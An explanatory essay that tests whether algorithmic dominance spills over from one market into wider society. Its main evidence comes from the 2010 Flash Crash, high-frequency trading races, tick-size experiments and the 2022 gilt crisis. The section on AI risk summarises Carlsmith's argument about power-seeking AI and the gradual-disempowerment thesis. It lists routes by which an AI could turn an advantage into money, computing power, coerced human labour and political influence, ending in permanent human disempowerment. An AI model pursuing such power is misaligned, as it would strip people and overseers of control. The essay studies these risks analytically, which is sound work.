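# Does algorithmic dominance of one market spill over into wider society? Evidence from trading, feeds and pricing

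## What does it mean for machine influence to spill over from one domain to another?

Algorithmic dominance means that automated systems make most of the decisions that set outcomes in one area of social life, such as a stock market. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) list trading, product recommendation and logistics among the decisions that people have begun to hand to algorithms, but they add that individual humans still guide most economic activity.

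When software controls a market, in the sense that its orders or price lists set prices there, its influence could spill over in two ways. It could harm people outside the market, or it could give the software or its owner control over outside decisions, such as whether a factory expands, how a town votes or what a council decides about housing. The argument that markets affect nearly everything mostly supports the first kind of spillover. The argument that a program that trades shares well may be able to do nothing else mostly counts against the second. Reasoning that confuses the two will go wrong.

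### Harm, influence and conversion of power

A domain is an area of social life with its own participants, rules and stakes. A stock market is one, and so are the news and electoral politics. A spillover is any effect of automated decisions in one domain on outcomes in another. That definition is deliberately wide, and it covers three kinds of effect that an imaginary navigation app can illustrate:

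- Harm spillover means costs that land outside the domain without giving anyone control there. The app sends motorway traffic through a village, and the villagers get the noise.
- Influence spillover means a lasting change in decisions outside the domain, with the automated system's outputs as the cause. The village council redesigns its streets around the app's routes and keeps the new layout.
- Conversion of power means the use of a position in one domain to gain control in another. The app's owner gives the council its traffic data only in return for a say over where the next road goes.

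Containment means that effects stay inside the domain or die out soon after leaving it. In the village example, traffic returns to the motorway after a week and nobody changes their plans.

Harm, influence and conversion can occur together, but none of them implies the others. A harm spillover can be enormous without changing who controls any institution outside the domain. Conversion can happen with no visible harm; the new road, for example, might be a good one. Conversion also requires someone, or something, that holds a position and uses it, whereas a harm such as traffic noise does not.

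Automated systems can make most of the decisions in a domain without any single system or firm controlling it. If a thousand competing programs do the trading on an exchange, machines dominate the exchange, but there may be nobody with enough power there to gain influence in another domain.

### Walzer on monopoly and dominance

Political philosophers have a developed account of conversion, though they use the word "dominance" differently. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer treats society as a set of spheres, each built around a social good with its own proper rule of distribution. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, gives some of Walzer's examples: medical care should go by need, public honour by merit and office by qualification.

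Walzer then distinguishes monopoly from dominance. People monopolise a good when they hold it against all rivals. A good is dominant when having it lets people command a wide range of other goods. A party that wins every office in a country has a monopoly of office, but office becomes dominant only if it also brings its holders better doctors, better schools for their children or business openings that other citizens do not get. Money is the chief dominant good in modern societies. *FuturICT* (2012), a paper on the ethics of information technology, gives the examples of using money to buy a vote, preferential medical treatment or a university degree.

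Walzer tolerates a good deal of monopoly. He objects to dominance because "the dominance of goods makes for the domination of people", and he would block the exchanges through which people use one good to obtain another. Under his rule, nobody should receive a good merely because they possess some other good, without regard to the meaning of the good they receive. Walzer accepts, as Knoll also points out, that the spheres have only relative autonomy and that events in one affect the others. His theory therefore gives no reason to treat every effect that crosses a boundary as an abuse.

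Algorithmic dominance is closer to what Walzer calls monopoly than to what he calls dominance, because it concerns who or what makes the decisions inside one domain. His dominance is closer to conversion of power. In his terms, the question about software and markets is whether a near-monopoly of decisions in one sphere becomes a good that commands other spheres. The fit is loose because Walzer makes moral judgements about goods that people hold, whereas algorithmic dominance is a description, and software may hold nothing in his sense even when its owner holds a great deal.

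Several scholars have applied Walzer's theory to technology companies. *Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024) uses it to analyse Big Tech's expansion into health, education and agriculture. Sharon's research team worries that these companies are using technical knowledge to gain unfair advantages in domains that are now going digital (Radboud University, *New digital tool reveals spheres of influence of big tech companies*).

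Sharon's best-known example is the contact-tracing tool that Apple and Google built during the Covid-19 pandemic. PublicSpaces' *Thinking beyond privacy* reports her argument that the two firms gave up access to users' data but became indispensable partners for the health sector because the tool was widely adopted. A critic who checked only the privacy protections would have missed this gain. Still, the firms could be indispensable without controlling health decisions, so the example would be stronger if it included a decision that Apple or Google had settled. It also shows people, rather than machines, extending power into a new domain, since managers at the two companies chose to enter the health sector and used software to do so.

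*Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil* (2022) argues that machine learning itself denies the autonomy of spheres from the outset, because a model can pick up a criterion in one sphere and use it to decide a prediction in another. For example, a shopping history could count against someone's job application. Information from one sphere would then have a real effect in another, which Walzer might well call unjust. But whether anyone has gained control of hiring depends on who runs the model and what employers do with its output.

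### The link to AI risk

Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI often have conversion of power in mind, even if they don't use the term. Carlsmith (2021) makes the argument unusually explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He states six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

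| Premise | Content | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some power-granting tasks (research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and execute plans, and that model the effects of gaining power | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| 3 | Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
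| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, say by collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars | 65% |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic cut in the value of the futures open to civilisation | 95% |

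Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith calls these numbers unstable and subjective, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first four premises multiply to about 13.5%, the implied chance of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI along this path. Multiplying by the fifth premise's 40% lowers this to about 5.4%. So on the 2021 numbers, in most futures where power-seeking AI does that much damage, humans do not permanently lose control.

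Carlsmith's reason is that the two outcomes are far apart. His threshold of a trillion dollars is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, by an estimate he cites, but government stayed in human hands. We can therefore infer little from a damage total about who is in control afterwards. Elsewhere he notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but, unlike a power-seeking system, does not work against the people cleaning it up.

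The systems in Carlsmith's argument need not beat humans in every strategically important domain, so a system with an advantage in one domain might have to use it to gain advantages in others. Carlsmith discusses several ways to do this: money from investing, selling or theft, extra computing power, hired or coerced human labour, control of automated factories, and influence over political debate. He stresses that each has limits. How much money a system could gain depends on where it starts and on the competition it faces, and developing new technology may require laboratories and time. He calls the step from seeking power (the fourth premise) to getting it (the fifth) "non-trivial".

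He also expects people to push back. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or ban some automated systems. He briefly considers a world in which humans cannot remove a misaligned system but limit it to "some contained domain" and share power with it. He thinks the situation would probably be dire by then, and that a system with long-term goals would still have the incentive and opportunity to expand.

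Some critics think there is hardly any gap between the fourth and fifth premises. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, summarised the view of a reviewer who does not expect misaligned AI to cause trillions of dollars of damage without also causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the range of capability that would cause only the damage was too narrow for developers to hit. He added that warnings might not help, since Covid-19 did not lead to a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or more dangerous). A record of contained failures is weak evidence about what more capable systems would do if he is right, but stronger evidence if capabilities grow more gradually.

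Kulveit and colleagues describe another way humans could be disempowered, which doesn't require a power-seeking machine. They treat the economy, culture and the state as linked systems that serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. They argue that as AI replaces that labour, each system can drift away from what people want, and there will be growing incentives to use influence in one system to gain influence in the others. They conclude that "we should not expect misalignment to remain confined to any specific societal system".

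Their historical support comes from human organisations. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its economic power to shape state policy and public attitudes. This is a good example of conversion and shows that the channels exist. It doesn't show how often dominance leads organisations to use them, because an industry that stayed in its own domain would not be cited as an example. Software that already runs much of a domain offers another kind of evidence, but trading programs and feeds are very different from the planning systems in Carlsmith's first premise.

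### Four tests and three cases

Comparing such different kinds of software calls for the same tests each time.

Reach is the set of decisions outside a domain that machine influence within it has changed. Someone outside the domain must have acted differently than they otherwise would have, or at least been left worse off. It is not enough for a company's managers to see a share price or for a voter to scroll through a feed.

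The size of a spillover is how much those decisions or costs changed, measured in units relevant to the outside domain. A large change in clicks or orders may lead to very little change in votes or investment. Where possible, the change should be measured against what would have happened under the previous arrangement, which usually had faults and spillovers of its own.

Duration is how long an effect lasts after its cause is gone. It distinguishes lasting influence from an effect that the software has to keep producing, and it bears on Carlsmith's fifth premise, in which the disempowerment is permanent. Testing duration requires a case in which the cause actually stopped, perhaps because an experiment ended or a firm dropped the software. The word "soon" in the definition of containment has no universal cut-off, because an hour is a long time on an exchange but a very short time in a legislature.

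The test for conversion is who gained, which might be the software's owner, a rival, a politician who learned to exploit the system, or nobody. Money is Walzer's chief example of a good that commands other goods, so an owner who grows rich inside one domain has acquired the means of conversion. But evidence of conversion would have to show the owner using that wealth, or the position behind it, to gain control in another domain.

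The tests apply to three cases. The first is stock exchanges, where the software includes high-frequency trading programs, which place and cancel orders within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Spillover here would mean effects on the wider economy of companies and savers. The second is social media, where feed algorithms select and order the posts each user sees. Spillover would mean effects on political opinion, parties, publishers and elections. The third is the markets for goods and housing, where pricing algorithms set or recommend prices using data on costs, demand and rivals. Spillover would mean effects beyond the buyers and sellers concerned.

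## How does a market run by machines crash, and what stops the crash?

A modern stock exchange is a computer that matches offers to buy with offers to sell, and many of those offers come from other computers. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. This event, the Flash Crash, is the best-documented failure of a market in which machines do much of the trading. It shows well how such a failure starts, and whether it ends by itself or because of a safeguard designed to stop it.

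### The order book and the fast traders

The exchange's software keeps an order book, a list of every offer that nobody has accepted yet. A trader who wants a particular price sends a limit order, such as an order to buy ten contracts at 99 or less, and it waits in the book until a seller accepts it. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which takes the best prices available immediately. When two buyers offer the same price, the software fills the earlier order first, so traders can make money by being faster.

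Suppose the order book holds bids for 500 contracts at 100, 500 at 99 and 500 at 98, and somebody sells 1,200 at once. The first 500 sell at 100, the next 500 at 99 and the last 200 at 98. The price has dropped by 2% although nobody has learned anything new about the contract's value. Usually other traders soon send new bids and the price recovers, but in a crash the new bids come too slowly.

Many bids come from market makers, who offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker who buys at 99 can sell at 100 and make 1, provided the price doesn't fall first. To limit that risk, market makers hold few contracts at any moment and try to end the day with almost none.

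High-frequency traders also buy and sell all day while holding little, but their speed lets them accept other people's offers first. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines every trade in one futures market over four days. In the three days before the crash, fast traders made about 34% of the purchases that accepted a waiting offer at the best price. Their share was almost 58% among the last 100 contracts sold before that price rose, but 15% just after the rise. This pattern fits what economists call quote sniping, in which a fast trader buys from a slower one who hasn't yet updated their price.

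Estimates of high-frequency firms' share of trading depend on which firms are counted. The most recent figure, from the trade publication Markets Media, is close to 45% of US share volume in 2025, but it includes non-bank market makers as well as high-frequency firms. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts high-frequency trading at just over half of US share volume and 24% to 43% of Europe's.

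These figures understate how much of the market machines run, because slower investors use programs too. The company whose sale features most in accounts of the 2010 crash was one of these investors.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled the market all day. By 2:40 p.m. in New York, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was down 4.35%, according to slides from the US share market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010).

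At 2:32 a mutual fund company had started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. Sellers gain when shares fall, and the company wanted to offset possible losses on shares it already owned. The main account of the day, a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), does not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas.

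The company left the sale to a program set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or time limit. Tying sales to volume can help hide a big order, because the program sells more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. But volume counts every trade, and one contract can change hands many times in a minute before it reaches someone who wants to keep it.

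For example, suppose the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and other trading comes to 1,000 contracts a minute. The program sells 90 contracts in its first minute. If the buyers keep them, total volume is 1,090, so the program sells 98 in the next minute and soon settles at 99 a minute. If fast traders instead resell each contract five times, the original sales and resales add 540 to the volume. The total is then 1,540, so the program sells 139 in the next minute.

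| Times traders resell each contract | Program sells in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 5 | 90 | 139 | 165 | 179 | 196 |
| 12 | 90 | 195 | 319 | 463 | no upper limit |

Each minute's sale is 0.09 × (other volume + (1 + number of resales per contract) × the previous minute's sale). If each contract is resold more than about ten times, each sale leads to a larger one and the sales never level off.

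Over the three previous days, the E-mini market traded about 99 contracts a second. At that pace, the program's rule would have had it sell about 530 a minute and finish in about two hours and twenty minutes. It actually sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. Worried investors were also trading heavily, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the extra speed came from resales.

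At first there were enough buyers, including fast traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between nearly identical assets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares, or funds that track the S&P 500, spreading the selling to the share market.

Then the fast traders began to sell as well. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the program for the remaining buyers. Soon they were mostly trading with one another. By the staff report's count, fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The staff called this "hot-potato" trading. Each trade added to the volume that the program used to set its selling speed.

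By 2:45:28 the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment a safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop orders, which become sell orders once the price falls to a chosen level. If such a chain would push the price more than six index points out of range, the software stops matching orders. Traders can still send and cancel them, and the market reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day.

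Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and then began to rise, even though the program was still selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that the program kept selling until 2:51.

Trading in some individual shares was then disrupted even more. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved abnormally, and as those systems paused, bids disappeared. In some shares, only stub quotes were left. Market makers had posted these at prices far from the market because the rules required them to quote something, and some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

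Small investors' stop orders made matters worse. Someone with a $40 share might have told a broker to sell if it fell to $38, expecting to get about $38. If the next bid was $15, the share sold for $15. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the plunge, and most shares had recovered too. The main indices ended the day about 3% down. The exchanges then cancelled trades made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. The investor who sold at $15 got the share back, but one who sold at $17, a fall of 57.5%, did not.

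### Who or what caused it?

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in his statement *Crash Cart* that the staff report showed there was "no one culprit". Researchers and lawyers have since argued about how to divide the blame.

CME, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, defended the mutual fund company. Misunderstood Finance (2010), a finance blog, quotes CME's reply that the sale was legitimate hedging and made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% while the program was running. These percentages have the same weakness as the program's rule, because both use a volume that includes all the resales.

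It is more useful to compare the sale with the gap between what long-term investors sold and what they bought, which Kirilenko and colleagues put at 33,944 contracts while the price was falling. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in those minutes. Without it, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced, provided everyone else had behaved the same way.

The fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of conference slides, Kyle (2014) argued that the fast traders' holdings were too small either to cause the crash or to prevent it.

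To find out whether fast traders made the fall worse, Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders had changed their behaviour when the price fell. They picked out the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, then measured how those holdings moved with the price, second by second. The pattern was much the same during the fall as on the three previous days, but it changed for slower market makers.

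Fast traders could still have made the crash worse, despite this result. Selling quickly to keep their holdings small does little harm when plenty of others want to buy, but it does more when a very large seller is competing for the last few bids. In a 2014 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. They were more cautious about cause in the published version, because prices and holdings affect each other.

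The data also contain only completed trades, so they can't show whether fast traders cancelled bids as the price fell. The staff report drew on an early version of this research, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, instead blame a breakdown in arbitrage between the many venues where trading takes place. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in others by buying from the seller and quickly reselling elsewhere. When they stop, the seller can reach only local buyers, and the price has to fall further to attract enough of them.

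Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that prices for the same share drifted apart across venues just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash. That timing fits the theory, but arbitrageurs may have stepped back because they saw the market becoming dangerous, in which case the drift was an early symptom. The paper calls its evidence "suggestive".

This account and the staff report, in which arbitrageurs spread the trouble by selling shares, could both be right about different minutes of the crash, even though they seem to conflict. Arbitrage limits the fall in the first market by passing some of the selling on to other markets, so when it stops, the first market has to absorb all the selling itself.

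The last suspect is Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in west London. Sarao was a spoofer, meaning that he placed very large sell orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, which let a spoofer buy cheaply. The National reported that he did this over five years with software he had designed.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 under an agreement with prosecutors, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. His guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but not how far his orders moved the market that afternoon, and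 he spoofed on many other days without a crash.

In the best-supported account, a nervous market had few buyers, a program sold without regard to price, and fast traders could hold only a small part of what it sold. The hot-potato trading probably made the program sell faster. Nobody in this account planned the crash, and no program had to do anything beyond its own narrow task.

### Where did the trillion dollars go?

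News reports often say that the crash wiped out $1 trillion. This figure is a change in market value, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares that exist. A company with a million shares at $40 each has a market value of $40 million. If one owner sells 100 shares at $36, the market value drops by $4 million, but the seller receives only $400 less than at $40, and the other owners have sold nothing. When the price returns to $40, the market value returns to $40 million.

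The real losses fell on people who sold at low prices and whose trades were not cancelled. FOW's figures give a rough upper limit on those losses. About 2 billion shares worth $56 billion changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, and more than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 prices. If that 98% had all sold at a 10% discount, the sellers would have lost about $6 billion. The other 2%, at an average price, were worth about another $1 billion, and they included the trades that the exchanges cancelled. So the losses on share sales were probably well under 1% of the widely quoted $1 trillion.

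Most of this money also went to someone else. A person who bought a share at $36 and still held it when the price returned to $40 gained what the seller had lost. The seller did not get that money back when the market recovered.

### Four later crashes

More crashes followed the one in 2010, including a brief fall in 2013 after a false news report. Kirilenko and colleagues remark that the 2010 crash seemed for a while like a freak event. Four cases with very different triggers are useful to compare.

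| Event | Trigger | Size | Duration | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Faulty software update at one firm | More than 4 million unwanted trades in 154 shares | About 45 minutes | More than $460 million for Knight |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | No single cause found | Ten-year yield fell by 0.16 percentage points and returned | 12 minutes | No large loss at any one firm |
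| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Heavy selling at a quiet hour | About 9% against the dollar | Mostly reversed within minutes | Losses for those who sold near the low |
| European shares, 2 May 2022 | Trader's typing error at Citigroup | $1.4 billion of unintended sales; main Swedish index down about 8% at worst | A few minutes | About $48 million for Citigroup, plus fines |

In 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a large US market maker, installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the last one, according to a 2013 SEC order. An old function on that server started running again and kept sending orders because it no longer checked whether customers' orders had already been filled. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares. The wider market was largely unharmed, but Knight needed a rescue from outside investors and merged with a rival the following year.

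US Treasuries, the government's bonds, trade in one of the world's busiest markets. One morning in October 2014, their prices jumped and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45. Weak economic news had already unsettled the market, but staff from five US agencies could not attribute the swing to any single cause.

Sterling fell just after midnight in London, when few people were trading it. A committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements blamed a combination of thin trading, sales by dealers hedging options, and stop orders.

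In the 2022 case, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024.

Prices mostly recovered in the last three cases, as they had in 2010, so brief falls like these are not limited to one exchange or one type of program. A firm can still be ruined while the market keeps operating, as Knight was, because a recovery in prices does not return the money the firm has already lost by buying high and selling low.

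### Do circuit breakers explain the recoveries?

A circuit breaker halts or limits trading when prices move too far too fast. The US had a breaker for the whole share market during the 2010 Flash Crash, but it did not trigger. Its first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow was down 9.16% around the low, according to SEC slides. At that time of day, a 10% fall would not have stopped trading anyway.

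US regulators and exchanges later lowered the thresholds, so that falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 now trigger a halt. They also added price bands for individual shares. A large company's share can normally trade only within 5% of its average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, the band runs from $38 to $42, so a sale at a penny is no longer possible. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

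The strongest evidence that halts also help prices to recover is the five-second pause in E-mini trading. According to IFM (2011), a study of whether price limits would have helped, the pause came just when the contract hit its low for the day. It plausibly helped by stopping the hot-potato trading and letting new bids collect in the book before anyone could sell into them.

The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, however. Stop Logic triggers only after an extreme fall, which is when bargain hunters are most likely to appear, so we don't know what would have happened without the five-second pause. Individual shares also recovered that afternoon without a market-wide halt, but they are not a clean comparison because the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in many of them.

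The later crashes suggest that prices can recover without a halt. Treasury prices recovered in 2014 while trading continued. CME did pause trading in sterling futures while sterling was falling, but the central banks' committee thought the pause may have made the fall worse. Many dealers used the futures price as a guide to what sterling was worth, and some stopped offering to buy when that price disappeared.

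Halts also fail to bring prices back when there is a good reason for the fall. The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as investors took in the economic damage from Covid-19, and share prices did not reach their low until 23 March. In China, a new circuit breaker may have sped up the selling it was meant to slow. In January 2016 it closed the stock market early on two of its first four trading days, as investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt locked them in, and the authorities then suspended it.

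A pause can give buyers time to arrive, but it only helps if they want to buy. In the flash crashes, buyers came back because the fall had little to do with what the shares, bonds or currency were worth. Price bands help more reliably, by blocking trades at absurd prices that would otherwise have to be cancelled. But they can cause trouble when many shares hit their limits at once. On 24 August 2015, the bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in US shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

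## Does machine trading affect the economy outside the exchange?

Crashes are rare, and the Flash Crash mostly hurt people who sold at the wrong moment. If machine trading changes the wider economy, much of the effect might come on ordinary days. It might change the trading costs that pension funds pass on to savers, or the share prices that companies rely on when they raise money and decide what to build.

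### Races for stale prices

The quote sniping that fast traders seem to have practised in 2010 is a form of latency arbitrage, which is profiting from a price that has just become out of date. Suppose a market maker offers shares at £10.00, and a price change on another exchange makes them worth £10.02. The market maker rushes to cancel the offer while several fast traders rush to accept it. If a trader gets there first, it gains 2p a share at the market maker's expense. Market makers know they will lose some of these races, so they set a slightly wider gap between their buying and selling prices for everybody.

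Ordinary trading records are a poor guide to how often traders race for the same price, because they leave out those who tried and failed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015. These messages include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the researchers could see who had been racing.

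A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK-listed companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

An average race was worth about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. The researchers estimated that races cost roughly 0.005% of the total amount traded. A pension fund that sold £50,000 of shares over a year and bought £50,000 of others would therefore lose about £5. They also estimated that races are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, and that a market design that eliminated them would cut the cost of trading by 17%. The global figure is extrapolated from one exchange in one country, so it is much less certain than the count of races.

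This is a harm spillover that reaches almost anyone with a pension, but the cost of £5 on £100,000 of trading is too small to change when anyone retires. A handful of trading firms received the gains, and the study shows no evidence that they used the money to gain control of anything else.

Bad weather is a separate test of whether the speed race raises trading costs. Some firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, which is faster than cable but works poorly in heavy rain. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, found that trading costs fell when storms disrupted these networks and took away the fastest firms' advantage.

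Algorithmic trading has made some shares cheaper for investors to trade. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to automate the updating of its published prices, starting with a few shares and adding others over several months. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) compares shares that already had the new system with shares that didn't. Automation encouraged more algorithmic trading and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies.

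The two findings are compatible. Replacing slow manual quotes with software made trading cheaper, and the race among the fastest firms then offset part of the saving. Savers are probably still better off overall than under manual quoting, at least in the shares of large companies.

### Do companies invest differently?

Share prices also carry information. If investors study a mining company and conclude that its new site is worthless, they sell, the price falls, and the company's managers may reconsider the site. This works only if somebody finds the research worth doing.

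Fast trading could make research less profitable. An investor who discovers that a $40 share is worth $44 has to buy gradually, because one huge order would push the price up immediately. If algorithms detect the buying and raise the price to $43 before the investor has bought much, most of the profit goes to traders who did no research, and the investor may decide not to do any next time.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) looked for this effect around companies' earnings announcements. If $3 of a share's $4 rise comes before the announcement, investors had already worked out most of the news, but if only $1 does, they had worked out much less. Using 54,879 combinations of a share and a quarter, Weller found that prices contained 9% to 13% less information before announcements for each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading (a standard deviation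 measures how much shares typically differ from the average). Prices can therefore absorb public news faster while containing less unpublished information.

Algorithms don't choose shares at random, however, so the shares they trade heavily may differ in other ways. Better evidence comes from an experiment by the SEC. For two years from October 2016, it raised the tick from one cent to five for about 1,200 randomly chosen smaller companies. Wider ticks tend to discourage algorithmic trading. Lee and Watts (2021), in *Tick Size Tolls*, found that algorithmic trading in these shares fell, prices contained more information before earnings announcements, and people looked up more of the companies' official filings.

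*The Effect of Tick Size on Managerial Learning from Stock Prices* (Ye, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) found that investment followed the share price more closely in companies with wider ticks, as it should if managers were learning more from the price. This is the most direct evidence that machine trading changes decisions outside the exchange, because the study measured what companies spent, and the companies with wider ticks were chosen at random.

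The same experiment also showed that companies could lose out if regulators discouraged fast trading. *The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks* (Albuquerque, Song and Yao, 2020) found that share prices fell by between 1.75% and 3.2% in companies whose shares had previously traded with narrow spreads. Investors pay less for a share that costs more to sell. A lower share price raises a company's cost of capital, because raising $100 million requires selling 5 million shares at $20 but about 5.13 million at $19.50.

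So machine trading may make it cheaper for companies to raise money while making share prices a poorer guide to how they should spend it. It is hard to say which effect matters more, because the experiment covered only smaller companies and cannot isolate the effect of the algorithms. A wider tick discourages algorithms but also raises trading costs directly. Machine trading can influence decisions that no trading firm meant to affect, such as a manager's decision to cancel a factory after reading a less informative share price.

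### The gilt crisis of 2022

Financial markets can affect the wider economy much more than this. In September and October 2022, trouble in the market for UK government bonds (gilts) reached pension schemes and the government within days, while mortgage costs were also rising fast. The main sellers were pension schemes and the funds that invested for them with borrowed money, and high-frequency trading did not cause the trouble.

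Many UK pension schemes have promised fixed incomes to people who will retire decades from now. When interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to meet those promises. Long-dated gilts offset this risk because their price rises when rates fall. Many schemes used a strategy called liability-driven investment, borrowing against the gilts they owned to buy more than they could afford outright.

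Suppose a fund has £100 of its own, borrows £200 and buys £300 of gilts, so its holdings are three times its own money. If gilts fall by 20%, the holdings are worth £240, but the fund still owes £200, so only £40 is its own and the ratio has doubled to six. To get back to three, the fund must either find another £40 or sell £120 of gilts, half of its holdings. If many funds sell at once, gilts fall further and each fund has to sell again.

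On 23 September the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without saying how the government would pay for them. The annual return that investors demanded on 30-year gilts rose from under 4% to more than 5% within a week. A rise of one percentage point lowers the price of bonds that long by close to a fifth. Pension schemes could sell other assets to support their funds, but selling them and moving the money took days, and trustees often had to approve it first.

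On 28 September the Bank of England began to buy gilts, and by 14 October it had bought £19.3 billion. It later told Parliament that without these purchases, funds would have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, in a market where about £12 billion normally changed hands each day. The Bank's researchers attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced selling.

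| | Flash Crash, 2010 | Gilt crisis, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sellers | One company's hedging program, followed by fast traders | Pension schemes and funds that had borrowed to buy gilts |
| Why they kept selling | The program ignored price, and fast traders limited their holdings | Falling prices left them with too little of their own money behind their debts |
| Time under stress | Less than an hour | About three weeks |
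| What helped to end it | A five-second pause and returning buyers | Central bank purchases, new money from pension schemes and a reversal of the tax cuts |
| Who was exposed | Investors who sold during the fall | Pension schemes, the government and, less directly, people who needed a mortgage |

Fast traders in 2010 held few contracts and could get out of them in seconds. The funds that sold gilts in 2022 had to sell a large part of a long-term holding, and as the price fell, they needed to sell more. A long pause in trading would not have solved this problem, because the funds would still have owed the money and could not have sold gilts to raise it. There was also less reason for prices to return to their earlier level, because the government's plans had changed.

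The tax cuts caused some of the wider effects directly. The average two-year fixed mortgage rate rose from 4.74% on the day of the announcement to 6.65% on 20 October, according to the data company Moneyfacts. Lenders base these rates largely on where they expect the Bank of England to set interest rates, and those expectations would have risen even if no pension scheme had borrowed. Pension schemes sold assets at bad prices, but many ended the year closer to being able to pay what they had promised, because higher interest rates reduced the sum they needed to hold to cover those promises.

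The political effect is clearer. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, his successor abandoned most of the tax cuts three days later, and Prime Minister Liz Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. The bond market had helped to change the government's policy and its leader. But the funds were trying to avoid collapse, and they did not turn their position into power over the Treasury. Rival politicians gained office.

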